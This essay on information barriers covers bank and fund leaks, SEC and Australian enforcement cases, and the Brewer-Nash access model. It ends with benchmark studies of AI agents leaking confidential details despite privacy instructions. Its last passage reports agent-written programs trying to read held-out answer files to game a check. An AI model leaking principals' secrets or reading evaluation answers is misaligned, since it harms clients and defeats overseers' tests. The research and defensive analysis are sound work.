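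Even so, risk management is a worrying route because banks can't close it. Financial stability rules require a bank to pool information about its risks, even though insider trading rules require it to keep some of that information apart. From July 2016, German law made banks with very large trading businesses move trading for their own profit into a separate company, but it kept risk management central. The researchers found similar signs of informed trading before and after the law. The law's broad exceptions make this an imperfect test, but a separate company may do little to stop leaks if the same unit sets limits for both sides.

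In a coalition of delegates, an agent that divided a shared budget could leak secrets in the same way. This inference from the banks is only as strong as the evidence about limits.

### Were the banks hiding something?

The way banks traded their borrowers' shares suggests that at least some information crossed the barrier deliberately. The main lenders' advantage was 10 to 13 percentage points greater where they had built a position from many trades, and the pattern changed when a bank became or stopped being a company's main lender. Small trades are less likely to attract a supervisor's attention. They also move the price less, but that is a reason to split orders for any company's shares, whether or not it borrows from the bank.

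The advantage also disappeared before events that moved the share price by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that the German market supervisor described in its annual reports for these years involved price moves of that size. Haselmann and colleagues infer that the banks avoided trades that would have drawn attention. But the barrier may instead have worked, because compliance staff can easily recognise such important news as material and may have monitored trading in those shares more closely. The trading data are consistent with both explanations.

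Other traders seem to have been suspicious. In private deals, where each side knows the other's identity, main lenders paid about one cent more per share for their borrowers' shares than on an anonymous exchange, and received about one cent less when they sold. That is more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Before good news, the banks tended to use exchanges for their larger purchases. Together, these patterns make it hard to believe that all the leaks were accidental, though they don't show what any particular trader knew.

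### Currency dealers and their sister funds

A large banking group often owns several investment funds and a dealer, which trades currencies with customers. A dealer that receives an enormous order for shekels learns that the exchange rate may move. A barrier is supposed to keep this information from the group's funds, which would gain by trading before the rate moved.

Lee and colleagues tested these barriers using the Bank of Israel's records of nearly all trades in the shekel. The December 2024 version of their study covers more than 20 million trades between January 2019 and March 2024, by 46 groups with dealers and 7,775 funds. Israeli regulators do not enforce these barriers, so a bank would not incriminate itself by reporting its trades accurately. The pressure to keep information apart comes from foreign regulators, especially the SEC.

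The researchers picked out days when a dealer made one of the largest 0.1% of its trades, assuming it then knew something especially valuable. They tested whether funds in the same group, its sister funds, traded more than usual around those days. For comparison, they used funds outside the group that never traded with the dealer, which would react to public news but would not receive tips. A shared data supplier could still make a dealer and its sister fund act alike, but then the fund should sometimes have traded first. The researchers found no rise in sister funds' trading before the dealer's large trades.

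A test that finds nothing is useful only if it would have found a leak. Lee and colleagues therefore tried it on outside funds that often traded with the dealer, because earlier research had shown that dealers share information with such customers. They left out any fund that traded with the dealer on the day or in the next five trading days, so that the large trade itself would not count as a response. These outside funds' trading rose by 0.76 standard deviations on the day of the large trade. (A standard deviation measures how much a fund's daily trading normally varies.)

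The researchers also checked whether members of a banking group would share information if nothing stopped them, by looking at funds in the same group, which have no barrier between them. When one fund made an exceptionally large trade, its sister funds' trading rose by 1.80 standard deviations even when the funds used different dealers, and by 3.15 when they shared one. So the groups had both the ability and the incentive to share information, at least between funds.

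The researchers found no clear rise in trading on one side of the barrier after a large trade on the other. They could rule out, with 95% confidence, an increase of more than 0.53 standard deviations in a fund's trading after its sister dealer's large trade. For dealers reacting to a sister fund's large trade, the limit was 0.082, while outside dealers' trading rose by about 0.19. Over the whole period, dealers and their own funds traded with each other only four times, for a total of $5.51.

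The limit for funds is loose, at about 70% of the outside funds' response, so a good deal of sharing could have gone unnoticed. This is partly because the median fund traded shekels only 18 times in the whole period. The evidence that funds did not pass information to their sister dealers is much stronger.

There was an exception when a dealer and its sister fund both did an unusually large share of their business in currency swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later. For these pairs, the estimates showed sharing across the barrier in both directions. Yet Lee and colleagues wrote that they had found no sharing in any of the groups they examined, including dealers and funds with the same specialisation.

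Splitting data into many groups tends to produce an occasional false positive, but two strong results in the same group are harder to dismiss. However, among the swap specialists, the test failed to detect dealers sharing information with outside funds, which it should have found. One of the two estimates also has the same standard error, to four decimal places, as an unrelated estimate elsewhere in the study, which suggests a copying mistake. The abstract of the 2026 version does not mention swaps, so it is unclear whether the exception remains in that version.

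### What changed in July 2018

The 2026 version, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* has accepted, includes data from before the SEC tightened its enforcement of barriers in July 2018. According to the abstract on the website of Nathan, one of the three researchers, it covers 25 million trades from 2018 to 2024. Before July 2018, dealers shared information with both their sister funds and outside funds that traded with them. Afterwards, they stopped sharing it with sister funds but continued sharing it with outside funds. Strict enforcement eliminated 99.0% of the profits that sister funds had made on days when their dealer probably had valuable information.

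The abstract does not identify the SEC's action. It may have been a case settled on 23 July 2018, in which the SEC charged a broker-dealer with inadequate procedures under section 15(g). JD Supra's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions* describes that case.

This is the best evidence that outside pressure can nearly stop leaks across a barrier, even though the banks still stand to gain from them. But the sample contains less than seven months of trading before the change, and something else that happened in mid-2018 could have affected the comparison. The outside funds reduce this worry, since a general change in the currency market should have affected them too. The 99.0% refers to profits, so leaks that earned no money would not reduce it.

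Enforcement also lowered trading costs for the sister funds, raised them for other funds, and made exchange rates slower to reflect new information. The sister funds' costs may have fallen because dealers stopped charging them extra on suspicion of inside knowledge, much as traders seem to have treated the German lenders. Dealers still shared information with outside funds, so the barrier protected customers with large orders against the bank's own funds but not against its other customers. A barrier inside a coalition of delegates would likewise not stop its members from sharing information with outsiders.

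### Why the studies disagree

Researchers were already divided before these two studies. Haselmann and colleagues cite Massa and Rehman (2008), who found that mutual funds traded profitably in the shares of companies that borrowed from a bank in the funds' own group. Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that institutional investors who took part in a company's loans earned unusually high returns around major changes to those loans. Lee and colleagues also cite Chen and Martin's (2011) study of bank-affiliated analysts' forecasts as evidence that barriers leaked.

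Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) examined individual trades that investment banks made for clients or as market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices. They found little sign that anyone had used what the banks' takeover advisers knew. They argued that their detailed data cast doubt on earlier findings to the contrary, many of which relied on investors' quarterly lists of holdings.

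The German study avoids this problem because it uses individual trades, and it may also explain why Griffin and his colleagues found so little. The German banks' advantage came from trades they labelled as being for their own profit. The study found no significant effect in their trades for clients or as market makers. These were the kinds of trades that Griffin and his colleagues had examined, so both results could be correct.

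The German and shekel studies differ in more ways.

| | German banks | Shekel dealers and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2017 | 2018 to 2024 |
| Secret | What a borrower tells its bank | What a dealer or fund knows when it makes a very large trade |
| Who might misuse it | The bank's own traders | A fund or dealer in the same group |
| Sign of a leak | Trades in the right direction before news | Unusually heavy trading around the large trade |
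| Finding | Main lenders traded as if informed | Dealers shared with sister funds before July 2018, but not afterwards |

Enforcement probably explains much of the difference. The German data come from before July 2018, when dealers in the shekel market were also sharing information with their sister funds. Lee and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, noting that the German study covered years when the Dodd-Frank Act was still coming into effect. But the SEC's actions may have affected a German bank's lending business less than an international currency dealer. The enforcement explanation also fits less well with a finding by Kondor and Pintér (2022), discussed by Lee and colleagues, that in the years after the post-crisis rules, funds earned more when their sister dealers did more business with well-connected clients. Repeating the German study with later data would help settle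 the question.

How the information leaks may also matter. A currency dealer and its sister fund have little legitimate reason to discuss a customer's order, so a regulator can demand that they stay separate. But a German bank's lenders and traders share a risk-management unit that has to know what both are doing. If trading limits revealed some of the lenders' confidential information to the traders, stricter enforcement might not have stopped those leaks.

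The type of market looks less important. Currency dealers have less time to leak, because information about a currency order loses its value within days, while news of a takeover can stay secret for weeks. But funds without a barrier between them reacted to each other's large trades on the same day, so lack of time did not prevent them from sharing information.

The shekel test measures how much a fund trades, so it would also miss a fund that used a tip to reverse or cancel a planned trade. The German study checks the direction of trades and can detect small advantages across thousands of events. This difference in method could explain why the shekel study found nothing after 2018, but not why the sharing stopped in July of that year. Stricter enforcement and a route that is easier to block seem to best explain the difference in results, though no study has separated their effects.

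### From suspicious trades to a failure rate

None of these studies gives a failure rate per barrier per year because, as at BT, nobody knows how many secrets could have leaked. The German study estimates how much better main lenders traded than other banks, and how much they earned from it. The shekel study estimates how much more sister firms traded when one of them probably had valuable information, and sets an upper limit on what the study might have missed. Both studies combine good barriers with bad ones, so a few very leaky banks could account for most of the German result.

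The German figures do allow a rough calculation, which is not in the study itself. Let f be the share of main lenders' trades around surprising events that leaked information guided, and let p be the chance that a trade of this kind would fit the suspicious pattern. If all the other trades fit the pattern 25.8% of the time, then

f × (p − 0.258) = 0.062.

f is about 8% if informed trades always fit the pattern, and about 26% if they fit it only half the time. Leaked information may therefore have guided between 8% and 26% of main lenders' trades in these situations, with a wide margin of error on both figures. This range does not measure the share of secrets that leaked, because a trader may learn a secret and do nothing with it, and most of what a bank knows about its borrowers never leads to a surprising announcement.

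Regulators could use the same method to look for leaks, much as Tuch proposed testing trading profits statistically. The German study is close to such a test of a whole group of banks, and it shows that supervisors already have the data. Testing a single bank would be harder, because a supervisor would need about 320 of its trades around surprising events, by a standard statistical calculation, to have a good chance of distinguishing a 32% rate from a 25.8% rate.

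Few banks would produce that many. The average company in the German sample had six to seven unscheduled events in six years, and about 60% of those moved the price by more than 2%. A bank would have to be the main lender to about 85 such companies for all six years and trade around every one of these events. The median bank in the sample was the main lender to one company. Even for a very large bank, a high score would not show which trades had relied on a secret. Tuch's test would probably be more useful for deciding which banks to inspect than for proving a case against one.

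Delegates should be easier to test than a bank's traders. An operator could run the same delegate twice on the same task, once with access to another principal's secret and once without, and compare what it did. Researchers can't do this with traders, so they need millions of trades to find an advantage of a few percentage points.

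## Why did the barriers fail in the cases that came to light?

Trading data can suggest that information crossed a barrier, but they rarely show who passed it on or why. Investigators who can read a firm's emails and phone records are more likely to find out. Their cases include only the failures that someone noticed, but these cases are the best evidence of how barriers fail in day-to-day work.

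### A bank that won business by leaking

In a block trade, a large shareholder privately sells a big batch of shares to a bank at a discount, and the bank resells them to other investors, often the same evening. If the bank can't find enough buyers, it is left holding shares that may fall in price. The seller wants secrecy because traders who hear about the sale may sell first and push the price down.

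The SEC (2024) charged Morgan Stanley over leaks from its desk that bought blocks of shares. From at least June 2018 to August 2021, the SEC said, Pawan Passi, who ran the desk, and a subordinate tipped off selected investors about upcoming sales. The investors shorted the shares, then bought shares from the block to close their short positions. This gave Morgan Stanley a ready buyer for part of each block, so it took less risk and could outbid other banks.

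The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) describes one example. At 1:35 pm on 19 March 2019, an investment company emailed Passi to invite bids for up to 43 million shares in Invitation Homes, and thanked him for "protecting the confidentiality of this discussion". Passi rang a hedge fund manager in London in the same minute. Between 2:10 pm and the close, the fund shorted 950,000 shares worth about $22 million, and the price fell by 1.3%. Morgan Stanley bought the 43 million shares, sold 2.5 million of them to the fund, and made about $3.4 million.

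If the leak caused the whole fall in the share price, it cost the seller about $13 million. The SEC did not claim that it did, and the seller would have struggled to prove it. Share prices fall for many reasons, and traders often expect a big shareholder to sell soon after a known restriction on selling ends, so a seller who suspected a leak could not easily rule out that traders had guessed. Some of Morgan Stanley's staff told shareholders that selling to one bank was safer than holding an auction, because fewer people would know about the sale.

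These leaks went to outsiders, as in the shekel study after July 2018. Morgan Stanley's internal barrier was also weak. Passi's desk, on the private side, asked public-side traders for help with pricing. It wall-crossed those traders first if the seller's shares were registered with the SEC for sale, but typically did not if the shares were unregistered. Public-side traders shorted some of the same shares while Passi's desk was still negotiating to buy them.

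The bank's surveillance raised alerts about some of these trades. In one case, the traders built up a short position on 16 and 17 February 2021, and the bank bought the block after the market closed on the 17th. Staff reviewed the alert almost a year later and decided that nobody could have traded on the secret during market hours, because the bank had bought the block after the close. They overlooked that negotiations were already under way when the traders took their position.

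Morgan Stanley dismissed Passi and his subordinate and paid more than $249 million, including $138.3 million in profits from 28 trades and an $83 million penalty. Passi was fined $250,000 and barred from parts of the industry. The SEC did not explain in its order how it discovered the leaks.

### Shared screens and shared passwords

Mizuho Securities, the American brokerage arm of a Japanese bank, had a clear rule barring its trading desks from seeing each other's orders. One desk in New York handled buybacks, in which companies buy their own shares. Another, the U.S. Desk, dealt with hedge funds and other large investors. Companies announce buyback programmes in advance but not which days they will buy, so a trader who knows the day has an advantage.

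According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018), the head trader on the U.S. Desk could open the other desk's order system from his own workstation. The other desk's traders also gave him the day's buyback orders almost every morning from about December 2012 to December 2014. The two desks were on the same floor, so staff could overhear each other. The head trader passed the orders on to his sales staff, and on several occasions he or the sales staff told customers about them.

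Traders could reveal a buyback without mentioning it. In January 2014, a company asked Mizuho to buy back a million of its shares on each of four days, up to 9.9% of a day's trading. Mizuho's traders told hedge funds about a "zero plus" or "tick sensitive" buyer, terms traders use for orders that avoid bidding the price up. Companies buying their own shares usually place orders with that limit, so the funds knew who was buying.

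The SEC did not identify any profit to Mizuho from this. Computer programs carried out at least 99.82% of the buyback trades, so the staff did not need the hedge funds' help to complete them. The staff were probably doing favours for valued customers, some of whom had asked for the information. Mizuho cut off the head trader's access in early 2015, shortly after learning of the SEC's investigation, and later moved buybacks to a private-side desk on a different floor. Mizuho paid $1.25 million. The order does not explain how this case came to light either.

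Virtu, an American trading firm, had a similar weakness, but nobody has shown that information leaked. One part of the firm carried out trades for large investors, and another traded with the firm's own money. The SEC (2023) alleged that for about 15 months from January 2018, Virtu failed to protect a database of customers' trades from its own traders, who could see who had bought or sold what, and at what price, by using a "widely known and frequently shared generic user name and password", as quoted in Tiger Brokers' *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*. Large investors often spread an order over several days, so their earlier trades can reveal what they will do next.

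FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges Over Customer Information Access Failures* adds the allegations that Virtu knew its traders had access but responded by letting more people log in at once, and that it kept no record of who had logged in. Virtu maintained that the data had been only "hypothetically accessible" to more staff than intended. It also said it had voluntarily told the SEC about the problem during a routine examination, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023).

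Virtu linked the problem to moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database. This detail is the most relevant to a coalition of delegates because it suggests that a merger can create a gap in a barrier without anyone deciding to share anything. Combining two systems usually means choosing one set of access rules, and the quickest choice is often to give everyone access. The same could happen when delegates start to share a memory or a set of tools, though one firm's account of its own mistake is weak evidence for this.

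### A tax adviser who helped write the tax law

From 2013, the Australian Treasury consulted outside experts in confidence about new laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. One of the experts was Peter Collins, who led international tax at PwC Australia. He also advised companies on their tax, and some of these clients would want to know about the new laws in advance. Collins shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and abroad, and PwC used it to sell companies ways to avoid the main new law before it took effect in January 2016.

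PwC had almost no barrier. Collins had signed a confidentiality agreement with the Treasury, and secrecy depended on him complying with it. PwC later acknowledged that it should have had specific procedures for managing such conflicts, in a statement included in documents from the Tax Practitioners Board (2023), which regulates Australian tax agents. A barrier would have been hard to build anyway, because Collins himself would have been on both sides of it. He could have stayed out of any PwC work on the new law, but his clients probably wanted him most for that work.

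The Australian Senate's *PwC* (2023) reports that PwC earned at least 2.5 million Australian dollars from the first round of this work. The schemes put about 180 million dollars of tax a year at risk. A leak can cost its victim far more than it earns the firm, so a secret is not safe just because the firm would profit little from leaking it.

The tax office noticed companies trying to avoid the law by April 2016 and demanded documents from the big accounting firms. PwC delayed the inquiry by claiming legal privilege over large numbers of documents. At the end of 2017, officials found hints in PwC's emails that Collins had broken his promise, but secrecy laws prevented them from giving the Treasury the details. This barrier inside the government seems to have helped protect Collins, who was leaking the government's secrets. He signed a third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury in February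 2018.

The police looked at some of the documents for about a year and found too little evidence for a formal investigation. The tax office did not refer the case to the Tax Practitioners Board until July 2020. The board eventually cancelled Collins's registration, banned him from reapplying for two years and ordered PwC to improve how it handled conflicts. The public learned of this in January 2023.

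In May a parliamentary committee published 144 pages of redacted emails. PwC's chief executive, who confirmed that he had received some of Collins's messages, stepped down within a week. The Treasury referred the matter to the police. PwC had not reported the breach, though the law required it to, and the senators concluded that it had deliberately covered it up for years.

### A firm that investigated itself and found nothing

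The KPMG Australia scandal of 2026 is more worrying in one respect, because someone inside the firm reported the problem and the firm still missed it. In 2024 a whistleblower alleged that KPMG staff had used confidential board papers from a client, the property company Lendlease, to help bid for the audits of Westpac, a bank, and Dexus, another property company. KPMG investigated and said that internal and external inquiries had not substantiated the claims.

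In June 2026, KPMG Australia's chairman told a parliamentary hearing about another leak. Unredacted information about the telephone company Optus had passed "through an ethical divider" to a KPMG team bidding to audit Optus's rival, Telstra (Claims Journal, *KPMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused*, 2026). The team gained little from the leak, since Telstra gave the job to Deloitte.

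The first investigation looks weak in hindsight. KPMG's law firm, Allens, interviewed 14 partners for half an hour each (Tse, *Resigning KPMG GC appeals to ‘benefit of hindsight’ during interview scrutiny*, 2026). On the Lendlease allegation, Allens spoke to nobody below partner level, although junior staff often do much of the work on a bid and may risk less by answering honestly. *KPMG legally advised that ‘no further action was needed’* (Tse, 2026) describes the advice KPMG received on the whistleblower's allegations. Allens later found the evidence about Optus.

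The firm's clients could not easily have found out on their own. KPMG told Lendlease about the allegations about a year after the whistleblower raised them, and the former chief executive, Andrew Yates, said he had not told Optus about the complaint. Yates and the head of audit had resigned in May 2026 over an investigation that lacked "necessary rigour", according to *KPMG Australia's CEO and audit head resign after failed whistleblower investigation* (Tjaardstra, 2026). Lendlease decided to replace KPMG as its auditor after nearly 70 years.

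In July, KPMG stopped taking new work from a state government and sacked a partner after further revelations about client information (Accounting Today, 2026, *KPMG stops new Australia state government work, sacks partner*). In August, a parliamentary committee questioned a former partner who had photographed confidential documents (Santhebennur, 2026, *How the KPMG inquiry tested surprising photo evidence*). Controls on who can open or copy a file do little to prevent someone from photographing it.

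### Which causes mattered, and who meant to leak

| Case | Main causes | Deliberate or careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | The bank profited from leaks; staff skipped or misapplied its rules | Deliberate towards outside investors; unclear between desks |
| Mizuho | One desk could use another's system; the barrier existed mostly on paper | Staff chose to pass orders on, perhaps out of habit |
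| Virtu | A shared password opened a shared database | Careless, if the SEC's allegations are right; no proven leak |
| PwC Australia | The firm profited; a senior partner sat on both sides; there was hardly a barrier | Deliberate |
| KPMG Australia | The firm stood to win audits; its first investigation was weak | Not yet clear for everyone involved |

Profit was the main motive in the worst cases. Morgan Stanley had written policies, annual training and a watch list, and Passi had attended the training. He had little reason to obey the rules, because leaking made his desk more competitive. In 2006 the SEC had penalised Morgan Stanley because it had not enforced its surveillance procedures for four years. More rules would probably not have helped much unless someone had enforced them against a profitable desk.

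Carelessness is easier to fix than intent. Mizuho could have withdrawn the head trader's access at any time in those two years, and Virtu could have given each employee a separate password. But the two are hard to tell apart when a firm benefits from leaving a weakness alone. A manager who never asks why two desks share a screen has leaked nothing but may still be glad of the result. BT's log is a better source than these cases on accidents from which nobody had much to gain.

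None of these five failures depended on staff moving between teams, the danger that most worried the judges in the KPMG and LeBoeuf cases. This may be because firms and courts already watch for such moves. A client can object to a move in advance because the person and date are known, but gets no warning before someone phones a hedge fund.

### How many failures does anyone see?

We know how three of these cases came to light. A whistleblower complained about KPMG, the tax office used its legal powers against PwC, and Virtu says it told the SEC itself. The owner of the secret was not the first to notice the leak in any of the three. Owners can rarely detect a leak because they see only the outcome, such as a lower share price or a lost contract. A firm can also disguise its trades, as the German banks may have done.

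The number of cases brought therefore depends on two unknowns:

share of events with a prosecution = share with a crime × chance that a crime leads to a prosecution.

Suppose prosecutors bring insider-trading cases over 5% of takeovers. Insider trading might affect only those takeovers, or it might affect 20% of takeovers, with prosecutors catching a quarter of it. We can't tell which from the prosecutions alone.

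In *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?*, the finance researchers Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš tried to separate how often insider trading happens from how likely it is to be caught. Their statistical model relies on factors that should affect either the temptation to trade or the chance of getting caught, but not both. They estimated that insider trading takes place in about one in five takeovers, and that there is at least four times as much of it as prosecutors pursue. Nobody can check these estimates directly, and they depend on the model's assumptions about what affects detection.

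Their figures cover all insider trading, including trades by company directors, their friends and outside lawyers, many of whom never crossed a barrier inside a firm, so multiplying the known barrier failures by four would be wrong. The true ratio of all barrier failures to known ones could well be higher, because an illegal share trade leaves a record that a supervisor can search. PwC's leak left no trades to find, only emails that the firm was trying to withhold. But a firm that logs access to its files may catch some leaks that a supervisor never would.

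Even so, a detection rate of a quarter would be bad news for deterrence. Morgan Stanley had to give up $138 million in profits and pay a penalty of $83 million. (Interest came on top, but the bank had also had the use of the money.) If leaking had earned it the whole $138 million, it would have come out ahead on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below

138 / (138 + 83) ≈ 62%.

This is too simple, because the bank would have made some of those profits honestly, which lowers the threshold, and it also risked losing clients and facing criminal charges. Passi lost his career, while his employer suffered no comparable loss. But the wide gap between 25% and 62% suggests that fines of this size work only if leaks are much easier to detect than insider trading in general.

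### Penalties without a proven leak

Enforcement records can also make barriers look worse than they are, because weak procedures violate section 15(g) even if nobody misuses a secret. In Mizuho's case, protected information did cross the barrier, but the SEC alleged no unlawful trading. In Virtu's case, it is uncertain whether protected information crossed the barrier. The firm argued that the SEC had not accused any employee of looking at the data or misusing it, as Corso (2023) reports in *Virtu Attacks SEC's 'Hypothetical' Information Security Suit*.

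That case ended in December 2025. Virtu's brokerage agreed to pay $2.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC dropped all its other claims, including that Virtu had misled customers about its barrier, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) took the settlement as a reminder that weak controls can lead to penalties without evidence of misuse. Counting the case as a leak would go beyond the evidence.

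Counting people can mislead in the same way. PwC gave the Australian Senate the names of 63 people who had received at least one email containing the Treasury's secrets. It pointed out that the email had gone to two large mailing lists and did not look like a breach of confidence. PwC had an obvious interest in keeping the list of culprits short, but it was probably right that some of the 63 had done nothing wrong. All of them had still received the secrets, so the number is a better measure of how far the leak spread than of how many people meant to misuse them.

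It still makes sense to penalise weak procedures, because a firm that keeps no records may leave no evidence of a leak. Investment Executive reports that the SEC alleged Virtu could not determine whether its traders had used the customers' data. If that is right, the lack of a log meant that the SEC could not prove misuse and Virtu could not show its customers that there had been none.

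## Can AI agents keep one client's information from another?

Banks and law firms depend on people to respect information barriers. In 1989 the computer scientists David Brewer and Michael Nash turned the banks' version into rules that a computer could enforce. Their model may suit AI agents better than people, because an operator can control every file an agent opens, but a bank can't control everything a banker overhears.

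### A barrier written as two rules

In the Brewer–Nash model, a dataset is everything the firm holds about one client. A conflict class is a group of datasets whose owners compete, such as two rival banks. Each file belongs to one dataset, and each dataset to one conflict class. Analysts may start with any client, but each file they open limits what they can do later.

The read rule lets an analyst open a file only if every file they have already read is in the same dataset as the new one or in a different conflict class. An analyst who has read bank A's file may read an oil company's file, but not bank B's.

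Each analyst can therefore hold at most one dataset per conflict class, because the rule blocks the analyst from opening a second from the same class. So a firm that advises four rival banks needs at least four analysts.

The read rule isn't enough by itself. Suppose Ann reads in bank A's file that the bank plans to stop lending to oil companies, and she writes this in the oil company's file. Ben has read bank B's file, but the rule still lets him open the oil company's file because oil is a different conflict class. When he does, he learns bank A's plans without opening bank A's file.

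The write rule prevents this. It lets an analyst write to a file only if everything the analyst has read so far comes from that file's own dataset. Ann has read bank A's file, so she can't write in the oil file, and Ben finds nothing there. In symbols, let D(x) be the dataset of file x and C(x) its conflict class. An analyst who has already read the files x₁, …, xₙ may

- read y if, for every i, D(xᵢ) = D(y) or C(xᵢ) ≠ C(y);
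- write to y if, for every i, D(xᵢ) = D(y).

The second rule is harsh because analysts lose the right to write as soon as they open a second dataset (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, 2024). Ann may read both bank A's file and the oil company's, but then she can't write to either. The model exempts sanitised information, which the firm has disguised so that nobody can tell whose it is.

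The model also makes no exception for above-the-wall functions. A risk manager who sees the bank's information about two rival borrowers breaks the read rule, yet international banking rules require a bank to have such a manager.

The computer scientist T. Y. Lin objected in 1989 that conflicts of interest don't divide clients into separate groups. For example, bank B might compete with both bank A and an insurer that have no conflict with each other. If all three are in one class, the model stops an analyst from working for both bank A and the insurer, though this would be harmless. If the insurer has its own class, one analyst may read both its file and bank B's, despite their conflict. A list of conflicting pairs solves the problem, and Capozucca and colleagues write that Lin's view is now mainstream. A coalition of delegates would probably need such a list too, since one principal's opponent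 is often another's friend.

Capozucca and colleagues used proof-checking software to verify all the theorems in the 1989 paper. They first had to tighten some definitions, because the paper was vague about what counted as a flow of information and when someone could write to a file. They could not agree whether permission to write to one includes permission to read it, so they covered both interpretations.

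These proofs cover only information that passes through the files, so the model doesn't stop Ann from telling Ben about bank A over lunch. The write rule is also awkward to run because the computer has to check it before every write. One version for the Unix operating system handles writing differently, and the researchers suspect that this complexity is one reason.

### What changes when the analyst is software

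An operator can run an agent as several copies, each with its own files and memory. This makes the write rule much easier to obey. Once Ann has read two clients' files, she can't write for either, and nobody can make her forget them. Robson Rhodes deleted its electronic files before its merger, but Attwood still remembered the Names' case. With an agent, the operator can delete a copy that has read both files and start one that has read neither.

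The operator can also log every file a copy opens and every message it sends. An inspector could then check the log instead of relying on sworn statements from solicitors, as the English courts had to.

Some commercial services already separate their users' memories. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Claude tie each stored memory to one user's account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and uses filters to return only the requesting user's. This is cheaper than separate storage, but one faulty filter could expose every user's memories, much as one shared password gave access to Virtu's database.

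Separating accounts is less useful when the agents are supposed to work together, because they have to share some information and hold back the rest.

### How much agents leak when told to protect privacy

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *PiSAs*, a set of 265 invented workplace scenarios. In each one, a team must make a decision, and its members hold different facts. For example, a hospital team may need to decide whether a patient can go home. A doctor knows whether the patient is stable, a physiotherapist knows how well the patient walks, and a social worker knows whether there is help at home. The scenarios also contain private details that should not affect the decision.

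The researchers labelled each fact by whether the task called for it and which users were entitled to know it. They compared three arrangements. In the first, one agent served the whole team and saw everything. In the other two, each user had a separate agent that saw only that user's information, and these agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly with each other. Every agent had strict instructions to protect privacy.

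They tested eight models, including two of the strongest available in autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The averages across models in the last three rows below are calculated from the published results.

| | One shared agent | Separate agents, with a coordinator | Separate agents, talking directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable details passed on, average | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
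| Same, GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Same, Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 11.4% |
| Hidden details that reached the wrong user's agent, average | All, by definition | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Necessary facts found, average | 96% | 70% | 57% |
| Correct decisions, average | 72% | 49% | 53% |

The shared agent scores 100% on hidden details only because all the users talk to it, so that figure is not a finding about its behaviour. In the first row, which is more informative, separate agents that talked directly passed on about half as many unsuitable details as a shared agent.

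Much of that improvement came from the agents sharing less of everything. Leaks fell by 48%, but the number of necessary facts the agents found also fell by 41%. Claude Fable 5.1 was better at telling the two apart. Its leaks fell by 72%, and the number of necessary facts it found fell by 32%. With every model and arrangement, the agents still either leaked something or missed something they needed in at least 80% of runs.

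These leak rates look somewhat worse than what an ordinary user would see. The researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a detail as leaked if it got out in any run. The single-run rate must therefore be between a third of the published figure and the full figure, or about 6% to 19% for agents that talked directly. The researchers also counted unsuitable details in the notes an agent gathered before deciding, even if the final answer left them out.

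How often agents leaked a secret depended more on the kind of secret than on the model. A shared agent running GPT-5.6 Sol leaked personal details unrelated to the task 0.2% of the time. For private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical appointment that makes someone unavailable at ten o'clock, the rate was 35.7%. For facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, it was 42.9%. Some of the leaks in that last category may have come more from misunderstanding the decision rules than from carelessness with secrets.

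This pattern is a problem for delegates because the secrets that matter most in a coalition are relevant to the members' shared task. A delegate selling a flat could easily keep quiet about its principal's health, but it would find it harder to withhold the lowest price the principal would accept, which is useful to everyone in the negotiation.

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol agents memory, in the form of private notes and a shared notebook, helped them find 14 to 25 percentage points more of the necessary facts. But it also raised the share of hidden details that reached the wrong user's agents from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strict the privacy instruction was. The agents sent fewer messages and wrote secrets in the notebook instead.

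Older experiments found similar weaknesses. *MAGPIE* (2025) gave agents 200 tasks that they could not complete without using private information. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, although both had explicit instructions not to. Newer models may do better, but the design of *MAGPIE* is closer to a real negotiation than that of *PiSAs*, because withholding information makes the task harder to complete.

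*AgentLeak* (2026) measured where information leaked as five models, all older than GPT-5, worked through 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. Splitting a job among several agents reduced leaks in the final answer from 43.2% to 27.2%, but counting leaks in the agents' internal communications as well raised the total to 68.9%. An internal message may do little harm if all the agents work for one person, but in a coalition each agent has a different principal, so every message between them may cross a barrier.

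Larger groups seem to make the problem worse. *MuPPET* (2026) found that assistants leaked substantially more in group conversations than in one-to-one conversations. An assistant in a group has to decide whether each piece of information suits each person present, so ten secrets and twelve people require 120 judgments. Existing defences reduced the leaks only partly and made the assistants less useful.

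In *PiSAs*, the agents cooperated and shared the same goals, so they had nothing to gain from a leak. The experiments therefore measured careless leaks, and they suggest that telling an agent to keep information confidential is a weak barrier even against these. An agent with a compromise objective might also have a motive to use what it knows.

### Locks instead of instructions

An operator can instead put a secret where the agent cannot reach it. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) reports a test of whether prediction programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 would read a file of answers meant for checking them. One prompt gave the model ordinary instructions. The other rewarded accuracy alone and told it to load any such data it could find.

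Every working program written under the second prompt tried to read the answers, and succeeded when they were accessible. When the researchers ran the same programs in an isolated environment, it blocked every attempt. Programs written under the ordinary prompt never tried. The experiment provides little evidence about how often agents ignore a plain instruction, because the second prompt encouraged them to look. It also involved test data, which is easier to lock away than a client's secret that the agent needs for its work.

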